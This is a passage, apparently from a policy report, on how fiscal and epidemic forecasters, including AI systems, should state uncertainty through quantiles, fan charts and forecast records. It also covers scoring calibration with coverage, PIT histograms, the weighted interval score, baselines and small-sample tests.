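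The same simulations gave a 39.6 per cent chance that federal debt would be a smaller share of GDP in 2030-31 than in 2025-26, although the central projection showed that share rising from 41.3 to 42.5 per cent. A debt target, which the International Monetary Fund has urged Canada to bring back, would therefore have failed on the central projection, even though it was about forty times more likely to be met than the promise that passed on that projection.

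By the time of the PBO's October 2026 update, ministers had announced measures costing $52.6 billion over five years, and the central projection showed the deficit ratio rising in 2027-28 and again, marginally, in 2029-30. The verdict had changed from pass to fail in under five months. A member of Parliament who had relied on the June probability instead of the verdict would have had to revise their view far less. This doesn't prove that the probability was right, because the June projection assumed no new measures and a single result can't show whether a probability was right anyway.

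### Choosing a format

Quantiles are the best minimum requirement for an AI system's forecasts, whatever the ministry later shows the public. Five quantiles, at 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 per cent, give a 50 per cent interval, a 90 per cent interval and a fair idea of the chance of crossing most thresholds, and an auditor can score them against outcomes. These five give little information about the extremes, so a hospital worried about a one-in-a-hundred surge should also ask for the 99th percentile.

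A *fan chart* draws quantiles as shaded bands that usually widen with time. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements survey of 25 central banks, found that almost 75 per cent published fan charts in 2025. Fan charts show clearly how quickly a forecast loses precision, but they treat each date separately. Nobody could have read the PBO's 1 per cent off its fan chart, because the bands do not show whether a high deficit one year tends to go with a high deficit the next. For a target that spans several years, forecasters have to keep the simulated paths.

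The probability of crossing a threshold is the easiest format to act on and fits in a sentence, but it leaves out the size of the miss. A government with a 44 per cent chance of missing its target might face a shortfall of £5 billion or £150 billion, and would need different precautions for each. The probability also covers only one threshold, so it works best alongside quantiles.

Scenarios without probabilities are most useful when the right response depends on the cause. The same survey gives the example of two shocks that raise inflation: households saving less than expected, and productivity growing more slowly than usual. GDP rises in the first case and falls in the second, so a central bank could not judge from an inflation interval alone how painful it would be to respond. About 45 per cent of the central banks published scenarios in 2025, up from about 25 per cent before the pandemic.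 Scenarios are difficult to choose. A bank that shows one or two draws attention to those risks and away from others. Mild scenarios add little to the central forecast, and severe ones may seem too unlikely to consider. Because these scenarios have no stated probabilities, a ministry can't meet a calibration requirement with them alone.

Some forecasters describe uncertainty in words. The OBR rates the uncertainty of every policy costing by its data, its modelling and the behaviour it assumes, and singles out those with a "high" or "very high" overall rating. *Hubris in Scorekeeping*, a newsletter essay on US budget estimates, proposes low, medium and high confidence labels for each main part of a cost estimate. Labels are easy to produce, and they help where there are too few past errors to build an interval from. Nobody can check their calibration until the forecaster attaches an error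 size to each word, but an auditor could check whether the costings with the highest uncertainty ratings had the largest errors. The OBR's ratings go back to December 2014, so an auditor could use them for this check.

### The forecast record

A forecast can't be scored, even in a well-chosen format, if people can argue afterwards about what it was. The forecaster should therefore fill in a record on the day of issue. The table shows example records for Canadian personal income tax and for the hospital group above.

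| Item | Tax receipts | Weekly hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision served | Whether the government's spring revenue plan is realistic | Whether to open a reserve ward |
| Quantity | Federal personal income tax revenue, in cash terms, not as a share of GDP | New admissions with laboratory-confirmed flu, all sites in the group |
| Period | Financial year 2026-27 | Sunday 10 to Saturday 16 January 2027 |
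| Date of issue | 4 June 2026 | Noon, 6 January 2027 |
| Median | $248.3 billion | 135 |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | $232.0 billion; $264.6 billion | 77; 237 |
| 25th and 75th percentiles | $241.6 billion; $255.0 billion | 107; 170 |
| Threshold probability | 37% chance of reaching the government's own forecast, $251.6 billion | 20% chance of more than 180 |
| Policy assumption | Budget 2025 and the 2026 spring update; no new measures; tariffs of May 2026 stay | No change to testing rules or visiting restrictions |
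| Input data | Economic data up to 8 May 2026 | Admissions recorded by 5 January 2027 |
| Figure that counts as the outturn | First published Public Accounts for 2026-27 | The group's count as it stands on 27 January 2027 |
| Stored copy | Forecast file, model version, code, input data and staff adjustments | The same, plus the system's output before staff changed it |

The PBO published the tax figure of $248.3 billion, the assumptions and the data cut-off. Its revenue table gives single numbers, so the quantiles and the 37 per cent are illustrative. They are based on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 per cent of the forecast. The hospital figures are invented.

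Each line prevents a particular dispute. Three weeks after the PBO's cut-off, Statistics Canada raised its estimate of growth in 2025 from 1.7 to 1.9 per cent. Forecasters who recorded the cut-off can show that they did not have the new figure, and an auditor rerunning the model can exclude it. The date for the hospital count matters because early counts are often incomplete, and waiting eleven days gives late reports time to arrive. A record should also cover changes of definition. The simplest rule is to score the forecast on the definition in force on the day it was issued.

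If a forecast states its policy assumption and a copy of the model is stored, an auditor can check the effect of a later policy change, such as a change in tax rates halfway through the year, by feeding the actual policy into the stored model and seeing how much of the error remains. The Bank of England did something similar for its first *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). Staff ran the actual paths of energy prices, interest rates and other inputs through the models behind the August 2021 forecast, and found that the changes in those inputs explained much of the peak inflation error. They could not have done this with only a saved PDF of the forecast. For an AI system, the copy has to include the exact version of the model and any written instructions that staff gave it, since a supplier may update or withdraw a model within months. Someone outside the forecasting team should hold the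 copy, with a time stamp.

### The case against numbers

Many serious forecasters think that a numerical probability often implies more knowledge than anyone has. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, made the best-known official statement of this view in his review of the Bank of England's forecasting.

Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, advised the Bank to stop publishing fan charts. Staff based the charts on the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, with less weight on 2020. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, then changed their width and tilt by judgement. Bernanke found that these changes had little or no explicit grounding in data, so the charts gave "a false sense of precision". The committee also adjusted each variable's chart without working through the effects on the others,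 although greater uncertainty about inflation should affect the outlook for unemployment. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the charts communicated little. He recommended replacing them with a regular section containing the record of past errors, an account of recent ones, a verbal assessment of risks and references to selected scenarios.

Conditional forecasts raise a further difficulty, which is whether their intervals should allow for the assumptions being wrong. The Bank assumes that interest rates will follow market prices and that the government will do only what it has announced. In February 2021 it projected high unemployment because the furlough scheme, which subsidised wages during the pandemic, was officially due to end, even though most people expected ministers to extend it. A 90 per cent interval covering only economic surprises under the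 announced policy could not have been checked directly once the policy changed. If the interval had also covered policy changes, the projection would have been far from its centre. This broader interval seems better for a ministry that has to plan for what actually happens, and an off-centre projection is a useful warning that the forecaster does not believe the assumption.

Bernanke's criticisms apply mainly to how the Bank made its charts, and much less to the use of probabilities. He thought that consistent charts would need hundreds of simulations and called this impractical, but the PBO runs thousands, and a machine-learning model can usually generate them with little computation. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) compared the old charts with a statistical model. They found the inflation charts relatively well calibrated and the GDP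 growth charts less so. The statistical model did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes. Researchers could make this comparison only because the Bank had published probabilities.

The Bank said that it would accept all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*. It went furthest in April 2026, after war in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices, when it published three scenarios and no central forecast. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, defended what the Bank had left out. "Even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there," he said, because the uncertainty remains in the model and in the committee's judgement. He noted that staff had set energy prices in the most severe scenario at roughly the 95th percentile of what options markets implied,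 so they had used a probability to help design a scenario that the Bank published without one. He also showed that the Bank had chosen the three scenarios from a grid of nine, which combined three paths for energy prices with three strengths of knock-on effect.

By July the Bank of England was using a central projection again. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November gives a central projection of inflation reaching about 5 per cent in mid-2027, along with two scenarios, one with higher inflation and one with weaker demand. The report shows what would push inflation off course, but not how likely either scenario is. That may suit a committee that meets eight times a year and can change its mind, but it is less helpful to a pension fund or a finance ministry that has to commit money for longer.

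The argument from deep uncertainty goes further than Bernanke's. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Some events have no useful record of past errors. In 2020, for example, there was no record of how often vaccines for a new coronavirus arrive within a year. Averaging the possibilities can also mislead. If a government would borrow £100 billion with an early vaccine and £300 billion without one, a forecast of £200 billion matches neither outcome, yet a fan chart would show it as the most likely.

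Forecasters can fix the second problem by giving each path its own range and a probability, but the first has no technical fix. A government that orders vaccine doses has still decided that their chance of working exceeds C / L, whether or not it writes the number down. Writing it down lets others challenge it and lets an auditor check it alongside many similar judgements. Ministers who can find a plan that works tolerably in every scenario may not need a probability, and they should prefer such a plan when the numbers are mostly guesswork. For an ordinary budget or a flu season, where past forecast errors are available, deep uncertainty is a reason to widen the interval and publish scenarios as well, but not to leave the interval out.

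The remaining practical objection is that ministers read only the central number. According to *Hubris in Scorekeeping*, staff at the CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the revenue effects of tax bills, make a version of this objection when they say that lawmakers would pick whichever figure in a range suited them. But lawmakers already do this with figures from think tanks and the White House, according to the essay. The format of a forecast's uncertainty seems to affect whether the media report it. Bernanke found that they rarely showed fan charts, but when the PBO published a single probability about a promise that people had heard of, a Canadian Press story opened with it (Lord 2026, *Budget watchdog forecasts deeper deficits than Ottawa projected in spring update*). Ministers can ignore a probability more easily than reporters can, so the surest way to make them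 use one is to write it into the rule they have to meet.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials often worry that the public will trust a forecast less if it comes with a range. *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper by McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), tested this in two experiments.

In the first study, 300 members of the British public and 75 experts looked at inflation forecasts in six formats: a single line, a fan chart, a plain range, a box plot, a dot plot of several forecasters' predictions and a dial like a speedometer. About 80 per cent of the public participants could pick out the most likely value in any format. The single line was the easiest to read, followed by the fan chart, but half of the public participants thought the line showed little uncertainty, when it gave no information about uncertainty. When asked how likely inflation was to fall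 within a given range, they answered correctly about 50 percentage points more often with the fan chart than with the line. The dial did about as well as the fan chart on accuracy, but people disliked it.

The second experiment, with 1,600 participants, tested how people respond when a forecast turns out to be wrong. Participants saw twelve years of inflation in an invented economy and made their own forecasts. They then saw the central bank's forecast, as either a line or a fan chart, and revised theirs. Next they learned the actual inflation for the first year, which differed from the bank's forecast by a random amount, and revised again. Finally, they saw an updated forecast from the bank. McMahon and colleagues measured how far each participant's forecast was from the bank's, and paid participants for accuracy.

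At first, people who saw a fan chart ended up 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's forecast than people who saw a line, in keeping with earlier experiments. The miss then undid most of the bank's influence. The share of participants within half a point of its two-year forecast had risen from 65 to 90 per cent when they saw it, and fell back to 65 after the miss. After large misses that took inflation away from where the bank expected it to settle, people who had seen a fan chart stayed 0.12 points closer to the bank's forecast than people who had seen a line. When the large miss was upwards, the gap was 0.25 points. McMahon and colleagues call this an insurance policy, and fan charts are better on balance if large misses are common enough. But the two formats did not differ significantly when averaged over all misses, and the difference after those large misses was no longer significant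 once the bank had updated its forecast.

The study measured trust only indirectly, by how close people stayed to a forecast, and its central bank was invented, so it had no reputation to lose. Still, the results suggest that officials who withhold a range to protect their credibility would do it very little harm by publishing the range. McMahon and colleagues also cite work in statistics that they read as suggesting that openness about uncertainty can promote trust.

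The result most relevant to a calibration rule is that participants stayed equally close to the bank after a miss whether they had seen a fan covering 70 per cent of possible outcomes or one covering 90 per cent. The wider fan did lead people to give more realistic ranges of their own. But every fan was calibrated, because the researchers drew it from the model that generated the outcomes. Nobody saw a 90 per cent band that failed four times in ten, so the experiment can't show whether the public would notice one.

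## Measuring whether stated uncertainty was right

On the day of publication, 90 per cent intervals that will miss the outturn four times in ten look the same as sound ones. An evaluator can tell them apart only later, by comparing a run of forecasts with the outturns. Evaluators usually measure coverage, the share of outturns that fell inside the intervals, then plot where the outturns fell within each forecast, and then calculate two scores that penalise wide intervals as well as misses. These steps need only the quantiles in the forecast record and the agreed outturn. Judging how much the results prove is harder, because official forecasts rarely produce enough of them.

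### Coverage at several levels

If l and u are the lower and upper ends of an interval, y is the outturn and N is the number of forecasts, then

coverage = (number of forecasts with l ≤ y ≤ u) / N.

An evaluator should calculate coverage for every interval the forecaster stated, because a system can be right at one level and wrong at another. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, published in 2024, reports coverage at two levels for the models in the CDC's flu hub. In 2021–22 the 95 per cent intervals of one model, the UMass trends ensemble, contained 97 per cent of outturns, but its 50 per cent intervals contained 71 per cent, so they were much too wide. In 2022–23 the 50 per cent intervals of the hub's own ensemble were slightly too wide, containing 56 per cent of outturns. Its 95 per cent intervals were much too narrow, containing only 81 per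 cent, so large misses were more common than the intervals implied.

It also helps to count the misses above and below the interval separately. A sound 90 per cent interval misses about 5 per cent of the time on each side. If ten of a hundred tax forecasts miss and revenue falls below the interval in all ten, coverage is exactly 90 per cent but the forecasts are biased.

When forecasts are of small counts, evaluators need a rule for interval endpoints that aren't whole numbers. FluSight's evaluators rounded each forecast's lower quantiles down and its upper quantiles up, so that no team's interval missed the actual count by only a fraction of a patient. This rounding can matter for flu admissions in Wyoming, but not for a national budget.

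### Where the outturns fell

Coverage records only whether the outturn fell inside the interval. The *probability integral transform* (PIT) also records where in the forecast it fell. It is

PIT = F(y),

where F(y) is the probability that the forecast gave to an outturn of y or less. Take a forecast shaped like a bell curve, centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 15. An outturn of 102 has a PIT of 0.55, close to the middle, and an outturn of 130 has a PIT of 0.98, far out in the upper tail.

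If the stated probabilities are right, the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a histogram with ten bars has about a tenth of the outturns in each. A U shape, with too many outturns at both ends, means the forecasts were too narrow. A hump in the middle means they were too wide. A pile on the left means outturns usually came in below the forecast, and a pile on the right means they usually came in above it. An evaluator who has only the five quantiles recommended earlier (5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 per cent) can still draw six bars, which should hold 5, 20, 25, 25, 20 and 5 per cent of the outturns.

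*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) shows these histograms for two flu models from the 2016–17 season, and both have humps. For one model, KCDE, hardly any outturns fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the forecast distribution, and the 80 per cent intervals contained every outturn.

Uneven bars can also arise by chance. With 100 independent forecasts and ten bars, a well-calibrated forecaster should average ten outturns per bar, but any one bar will hold between 5 and 16 about 95 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten bars falls outside that range is roughly one in three. With 20 forecasts, each bar holds only two outturns on average, so the shape means almost nothing.

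Forecasts can produce a flat histogram and still be seriously wrong. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, simulated 8,000 daily returns on an asset whose volatility rose and fell, and tested several forecasters on the second half. One forecaster issued the same distribution every day, equal to the long-run spread of returns. Its histogram was almost perfectly flat because its forecasts were too narrow in turbulent spells and too wide in calm ones, and the two errors cancelled out. The fault appeared only when the researchers checked whether extreme PIT values clustered together, which should not happen if the forecasts are right. An epidemic model that is too cautious all summer and overconfident every autumn could also produce a flat histogram.

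### The interval score

Worthlessly wide intervals can pass a coverage test, so evaluators also use the *interval score*, which charges for width:

interval score = (u − l)
  + (2/α) × (l − y), if y is below l
  + (2/α) × (y − u), if y is above u.

Here α is the stated chance of a miss, so it is 0.1 for a 90 per cent interval and 2/α is 20. The first line is the width of the interval. The other two are penalties for a miss, and they grow with the distance between the outturn and the nearer end of the interval. Lower scores are better. A 90 per cent interval of 75 to 125 scores 50 if the outturn is 102, and 50 + 20 × 5 = 150 if the outturn is 130.

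The interval score is a *proper scoring rule*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster who believes the distribution F gets the best expected score by reporting F. Suppose a forecaster is deciding whether to raise u by one unit. Doing so adds a one-point penalty for width and removes 20 penalty points if the outturn is above u, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an outturn above u is more than 1 in 20. The best u is therefore the value that the forecaster believes the outturn has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding, which is what the upper end of a 90 per cent interval is meant to be. The hospital manager's rule for opening a ward, p > C / L, has the same structure.

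Suppose outturns follow a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 15. An honest forecaster always gives a 90 per cent interval of about 75 to 125 and scores about 62 on average. Another forecaster gives an interval of 0 to 200 nine times out of ten and the single point 100 the tenth time. That forecaster also achieves exactly 90 per cent coverage, but scores about 204 on average.

FluSight itself used a scoring rule that forecasters could game. Until the 2018–19 season, teams spread probability over numbered bins, and the score counted the probability in bins near the outcome as well as in the correct one. This was meant to reward forecasts that were close enough for practical purposes. Suppose the rule forgives an error of one bin, and a team thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall in any of three neighbouring bins. If the team gives each bin a third, it gets full marks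 only when the outcome falls in the middle one. If it puts all its probability in the middle bin, it gets full marks in all three cases, so the rule rewards it for claiming more certainty than it has.

### The weighted interval score, by hand

The interval score judges one interval. The *weighted interval score* (WIS) combines the median with all the intervals a forecaster has stated:

WIS = [w₀ × |y − m| + w₁ × IS₁ + w₂ × IS₂ + … ] / (K + ½).

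In this formula, m is the median, |y − m| is the size of the miss, K is the number of intervals, and IS₁, IS₂ and so on are their interval scores. The usual weights are w₀ = ½ for the median and α/2 for each interval, which is ¼ for a 50 per cent interval and 1/20 for a 90 per cent one. The score is in the units of the forecast, such as admissions or pounds, and lower is better. For a point forecast, the WIS is the size of the miss, so an evaluator can compare a system that states intervals with one that doesn't.

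Two example forecasts, A and B, both have a median of 100. Forecast A has a 50 per cent interval of 90 to 110 and a 90 per cent interval of 75 to 125. Forecast B has wider intervals of 85 to 115 and 60 to 140.

| Step | A, outturn 130 | B, outturn 130 | A, outturn 102 | B, outturn 102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the miss from the median | 15 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the 50 per cent interval | 20 + 4 × 20 = 100 | 30 + 4 × 15 = 90 | 20 | 30 |
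| Multiplied by ¼ | 25 | 22.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Score of the 90 per cent interval | 50 + 20 × 5 = 150 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Multiplied by 1/20 | 7.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Total | 47.5 | 41.5 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| WIS (total divided by 2.5) | 19.0 | 16.6 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

B's WIS is 1.6 points higher (worse) than A's in the quiet year and 2.4 points lower in the bad one, so which is better depends on how common bad years are. If outturns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, A is close to calibrated, while B's 90 per cent intervals contain 99 per cent of outturns. An auditor who only required coverage of at least 90 per cent would pass B easily, but the WIS penalises the unnecessary width, and B averages 8.0 to A's 7.4. If the standard deviation is 25 instead, B does better, averaging 12.4 to A's 13.3.

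The WIS also splits into parts that show why a forecast scored badly. At an outturn of 130, width accounts for 3.0 of A's 19.0 points and underprediction for the other 16.0. For B the figures are 4.6 and 12.0. In the 2016–17 flu season, KCDE and a standard time-series model, SARIMA, produced intervals of similar width, but SARIMA's penalties for misses were much larger, so its average score was 0.35 percentage points against KCDE's 0.25. KCDE was less well calibrated than SARIMA, whose 80 per cent intervals contained 88 per cent of outturns, but KCDE's forecasts were more useful.

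*EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the WIS the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. Hubs usually calculate it from a median and 11 intervals, from 10 to 98 per cent. But the formula has changed. An early draft by Bracher and colleagues gave the median more weight and divided by K + 1, which would raise A's score at 130 from 19.0 to 20.8. A requirement should therefore include the formula, or name the software and its version. FluSight's evaluators used version 1.2.2 of scoringutils, a free package documented in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022).

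The main alternative to the WIS is the *log score*, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. It needs a full distribution, not a few quantiles, and it ignores how far the forecast was from the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a value that turned out to be 190. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and forecast G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. F gets the better log score because its wider spread made 190 slightly more probable. G gets the better WIS, 87.8 to F's 103.9 (lower is better), because it was closer. A hospital preparing for each forecast's 95th percentile would have had 118 beds under F and 128 under G, so G was the better guide, although both were poor.

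The log score's strictness is sometimes an advantage. Two of the 26 models in the 2016–17 flu challenge scored well on WIS and exceptionally badly on the log score, because their central forecasts were accurate but they gave far too little probability to extreme outcomes. A ministry that worries most about rare disasters should look at both scores. Diebold and colleagues showed that users who weigh errors differently can rank the same two wrong forecasts in opposite orders, so no score can rank forecasts for everyone. All of these users would prefer the correct distribution, so it makes sense to test calibration as well as compare scores.

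### A baseline to beat

A WIS of 52 is hard to judge alone because it might be excellent for California in December and terrible for Vermont in May. An evaluator also needs the score of a simple method on the same forecasts, and FluSight's baseline is a good example to follow. Its median for each of the next four weeks is last week's count. Its intervals come from past week-to-week changes in that state, counting each change as both a rise and a fall. A finance ministry could build an equivalent from last year's figure and the past errors of using that figure as a forecast, or from the two-year average that beat the OBR's long-range productivity forecasts.

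Comparing averages is fair only if everyone forecast the same things. Teams skip weeks, and a team that skips the hard ones will have a flattering average. Hubs therefore use *relative WIS*, which *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) sets out. For each pair of models, the evaluator divides one model's mean WIS by the other's, using only forecasts that both submitted. If θ₁, θ₂ and so on are a model's ratios against each of the M models, its overall figure is

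θ = (θ₁ × θ₂ × … × θ_M)^(1/M).

Dividing this by the baseline's figure gives the baseline a score of 1, and a model that scores below 1 beats it. In 2022–23 the InfluPaint model from the University of North Carolina had a mean WIS of 61.1, better than the baseline's 67.7. But it had submitted only 76 per cent of the possible forecasts, and its relative WIS was 1.05, meaning that on the forecasts it shared with other models it did slightly worse than the baseline, which assumes nothing will change.

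Many serious models fail to beat the baseline. Only six of 23 did so in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. Beating it does not show that a model is calibrated. The best model of 2022–23 had a relative WIS of 0.61, but its 95 per cent intervals contained only 78 per cent of outturns, and the baseline's contained 74 per cent. A requirement should include a coverage test as well as a comparison with the baseline, because the best available system can still be badly overconfident.

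### Twenty forecasts

Suppose an auditor has twenty independent 90 per cent intervals, for example from twenty years of annual forecasts. A sound forecaster should have about 18 hits, meaning outturns inside the interval. The auditor decides to raise an alarm at 15 or fewer. The chance of accusing a sound forecaster is

P(15 or fewer) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(20−k), summed over k = 0 to 15, ≈ 0.04.

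An auditor might flag any forecaster whose 90 per cent intervals contain 15 or fewer of twenty annual outturns. If the intervals really contain only three outturns in four, the forecaster is seriously overconfident, but this test will catch the problem only 59 per cent of the time. If the true coverage is 80 per cent, the figure is 37 per cent. Raising the threshold to 16 hits increases the chance of catching the 75 per cent forecaster to 77 per cent, but it also wrongly flags one sound forecaster in eight. Even with the threshold at 15, a ministry that tests 25 sound systems should expect to flag about one of them.

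Bank regulators have dealt with the same trade-off since the 1990s. Banks forecast the loss that they should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and supervisors count the misses, the days when the loss was worse, over 250 days. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates for different cut-offs. If supervisors reject every model with five or more misses, they reject 10.8 per cent of accurate models and accept 12.8 per cent of models that actually cover losses on only 97 per cent of days. If they wait for seven misses, the rates are 1.4 and 37.5 per cent. Because no cut-off keeps both errors low, the Committee uses three zones. Up to four misses is green, five to nine is amber, and ten or more is red. In the amber zone, the supervisor asks for more information and the bank must hold more capital for each extra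 miss.

The same rule applied to twenty 90 per cent intervals would put green at three misses or fewer, amber at four to seven and red at eight or more. A forecaster whose intervals had 90 per cent coverage would leave the green zone 13 per cent of the time and almost never reach red. One with 75 per cent coverage would leave green 77 per cent of the time but reach red only 10 per cent. The three zones suit official forecasts, because an amber result can lead to questions instead of a ban. But a bank collects 250 results in a year, and an annual budget forecast would take 250 years to produce as many.

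### Forecasts that fail together

All these calculations treat forecasts as independent, although one shock can make several official forecasts wrong at once. Overlapping horizons make this worse, since five-year forecasts issued a year apart share four of their years. Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting overlapping forecasts into sub-series that do not overlap. Two-step forecasts, for example, would be split into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones. An evaluator tests each sub-series with a proportionately stricter threshold and rejects the forecasts if any sub-series fails. Diebold and colleagues expected this to do little harm with the huge datasets of finance, but thirty annual five-year forecasts would give five series of only six forecasts each.

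This problem can make weak evidence look strong. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to estimate how French people changed their social contacts during COVID-19, and reported that 96.2 per cent of outcomes fell inside their 95 per cent intervals. They forecast one, two, three and four weeks ahead in each of 13 consecutive weeks in autumn 2020, so the figure corresponds to 50 of 52 forecasts. But all 52 concern the same epidemic wave, and 13 weeks contain only about three separate four-week periods. The result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence of how well the method would do in another wave.

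Pooling regions has the same effect. In 2022–23 the FluSight ensemble's one-week-ahead 95 per cent intervals had 86 per cent coverage over the season. In the worst week, coverage across the 52 states and territories was 29 per cent, so about 37 of them missed at once. Four weeks ahead, the worst week was 15 per cent. A rough correction is to replace n regions with

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between misses in different regions in the same week. With 50 states and an illustrative ρ of 0.3, each week is worth about three independent forecasts. A season of 20 weeks yields 1,000 scored forecasts that carry as much information about coverage as roughly 64.

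Misses can also cluster in time. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, argued that the right overall miss rate is not enough, because a miss this week should not make one next week more likely. Testing for this as well as for the overall rate is called testing *conditional coverage*. The evaluator goes through the record in pairs of consecutive periods and counts four things: n₀₀, a hit followed by a hit; n₀₁, a hit followed by a miss; n₁₀, a miss followed by a hit; and n₁₁, a miss followed by a miss. From these come three miss rates: π₀ = n₀₁ / (n₀₀ + n₀₁) after a hit, π₁ = n₁₁ / (n₁₀ + n₁₁) after a miss, and π overall. The test statistic, as *Data-Driven Risk Measurement by SV-GARCH-EVT Model* (2022) gives it, is

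LR = −2 × ln { [(1 − π)^(n₀₀ + n₁₀) × π^(n₀₁ + n₁₁)] / [(1 − π₀)^n₀₀ × π₀^n₀₁ × (1 − π₁)^n₁₀ × π₁^n₁₁] }.

The numerator is the probability of the record if the miss rate is constant, and the denominator is its probability if the rate depends on whether the previous forecast missed. If misses are independent, LR exceeds 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time.

If a forecast with 90 per cent intervals is checked over 100 pairs of consecutive weeks, and ten of the second weeks are misses, coverage is exactly right. But if six of those ten misses came straight after another miss, when chance would produce about one, the misses are clustered. Then n₀₀ = 86, n₀₁ = 4, n₁₀ = 4 and n₁₁ = 6, so the miss rate is 4 per cent after a hit and 60 per cent after a miss. LR is 18.8, far above the threshold. A hospital using these forecasts could find them reliable for months and then wrong for most of a surge.

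Christoffersen's full test adds a second statistic for the overall miss rate. It is better than a simple count of misses but still weak. Lopez (1998) simulated 250-day records 1,000 times in a Federal Reserve study, *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*. One faulty model assumed constant volatility, at the right long-run level, when the true volatility kept changing. Counting misses caught it 21 per cent of the time and the full test 25 per cent. For a model that relied on the previous 500 days' returns, the rates were 23 and 33 per cent.

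The test can also mislead in two ways when applied to epidemic forecasts. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found it inappropriate when volatility follows a regular cycle, as flu does with the seasons, and proposed a regression-based test instead. An evaluator can apply the idea by checking whether anything known on the forecast date, such as the month or last week's growth, predicts a miss. The second problem comes from pooling states. If one state misses half the time and another never does, a miss tends to follow a miss in the combined record, even if neither state's misses cluster. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) avoids this by calculating how many back-to-back misses to expect by chance in each series, which is K × (K − 1) / N for K misses in N consecutive periods. A state with four misses in 20 weeks should have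 0.6 such pairs, and the evaluator adds up the excess over the expected number across all states.

Evaluators can check coverage in surges more fairly if they define a surge by what people knew on the forecast date, for example that admissions had risen by a fifth in each of the previous two weeks. If they instead pick the weeks in which admissions jumped by more than anyone expected, they are selecting the forecasts that missed, so even a perfect forecaster will look overconfident.

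### Large states and small states

Averaging the WIS over regions tends to give more weight to regions with larger counts. A model that forecasts 200 deaths when 400 occur misses by 200, and one that forecasts two when four occur misses by two. The first error has a hundred times the influence on the average, although both forecasts were half the actual number. Bracher and colleagues think this is right because more lives are at stake. FluSight's evaluators nevertheless left the national total out of their state averages because it could dominate them.

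Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend also scoring the logarithms of the forecasts and outturns. The WIS stays proper because taking logarithms keeps every number in the same order. On this scale both errors above are ln 2, or 0.69, so the score measures relative error. It also measures how well the model predicted the epidemic's growth rate. Ordinary scoring penalises equal errors in the growth rate unequally. Suppose weekly cases are steady at 1,000. A model that wrongly predicts they will shrink at a rate of 0.2 a week forecasts 449 cases four weeks ahead and misses by 551. A model that wrongly predicts growth at the same rate forecasts 2,226 and misses by 1,226, more than twice as much.

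The choice of scale can change which model ranks best. When Bosse and colleagues rescored the European COVID-19 hub on the log scale, the rankings changed, because models were penalised more for missing the start of a wave and less for missing the downturn. In FluSight the same five models led on both scales. But in 2022–23 one model, from Johns Hopkins University, had a relative WIS of 1.88 on the ordinary scale, nearly twice as bad as the baseline, and 0.82 on the log scale, better than the baseline. The ministry should therefore choose the scale before it sees any results. The ordinary scale seems better for hospital beds, because the number of beds is limited, and the log scale seems better for early warning. Borrowing is negative when there is a surplus, and negative numbers have no logarithm, so an evaluator comparing borrowing across years should divide by GDP instead.

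### What 10, 50 and 1,000 forecasts can show

The table assumes 90 per cent intervals and independent forecasts. The second column gives the range of true coverage consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with intervals that have contained exactly 90 per cent of outcomes so far. Because real forecasts are often not independent, the 1,000 state forecasts from a 20-week season belong near the 50 row, and thirty years of overlapping five-year forecasts belong near the 10 row. Population projections may never have enough independent outcomes to move beyond the 10 row.

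| Scored forecasts | True coverage if 90% were hits | Alarm at | Sound forecaster accused | Forecaster with 80% coverage caught | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% to 99.7% | 7 hits or fewer | 7% | 32% | Only gross failure is visible. Six hits or fewer justify an investigation, but ten out of ten does not show that the intervals are sound. The sizes of the misses say more than their number. |
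| 50 | 78% to 97% | 41 hits or fewer | 6% | 69% | Serious overconfidence usually shows, and so does a consistent bias. Small faults do not. The misses are too few to split by season or phase, but there are enough errors to start adjusting widths with methods such as conformal prediction. |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 884 hits or fewer | 5% | Almost 100% | Even 87% coverage triggers the alarm about nine times in ten. The evaluator can check coverage by horizon, region and phase, test whether misses cluster and read a PIT histogram with confidence. |

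## How well calibrated AI forecasts are

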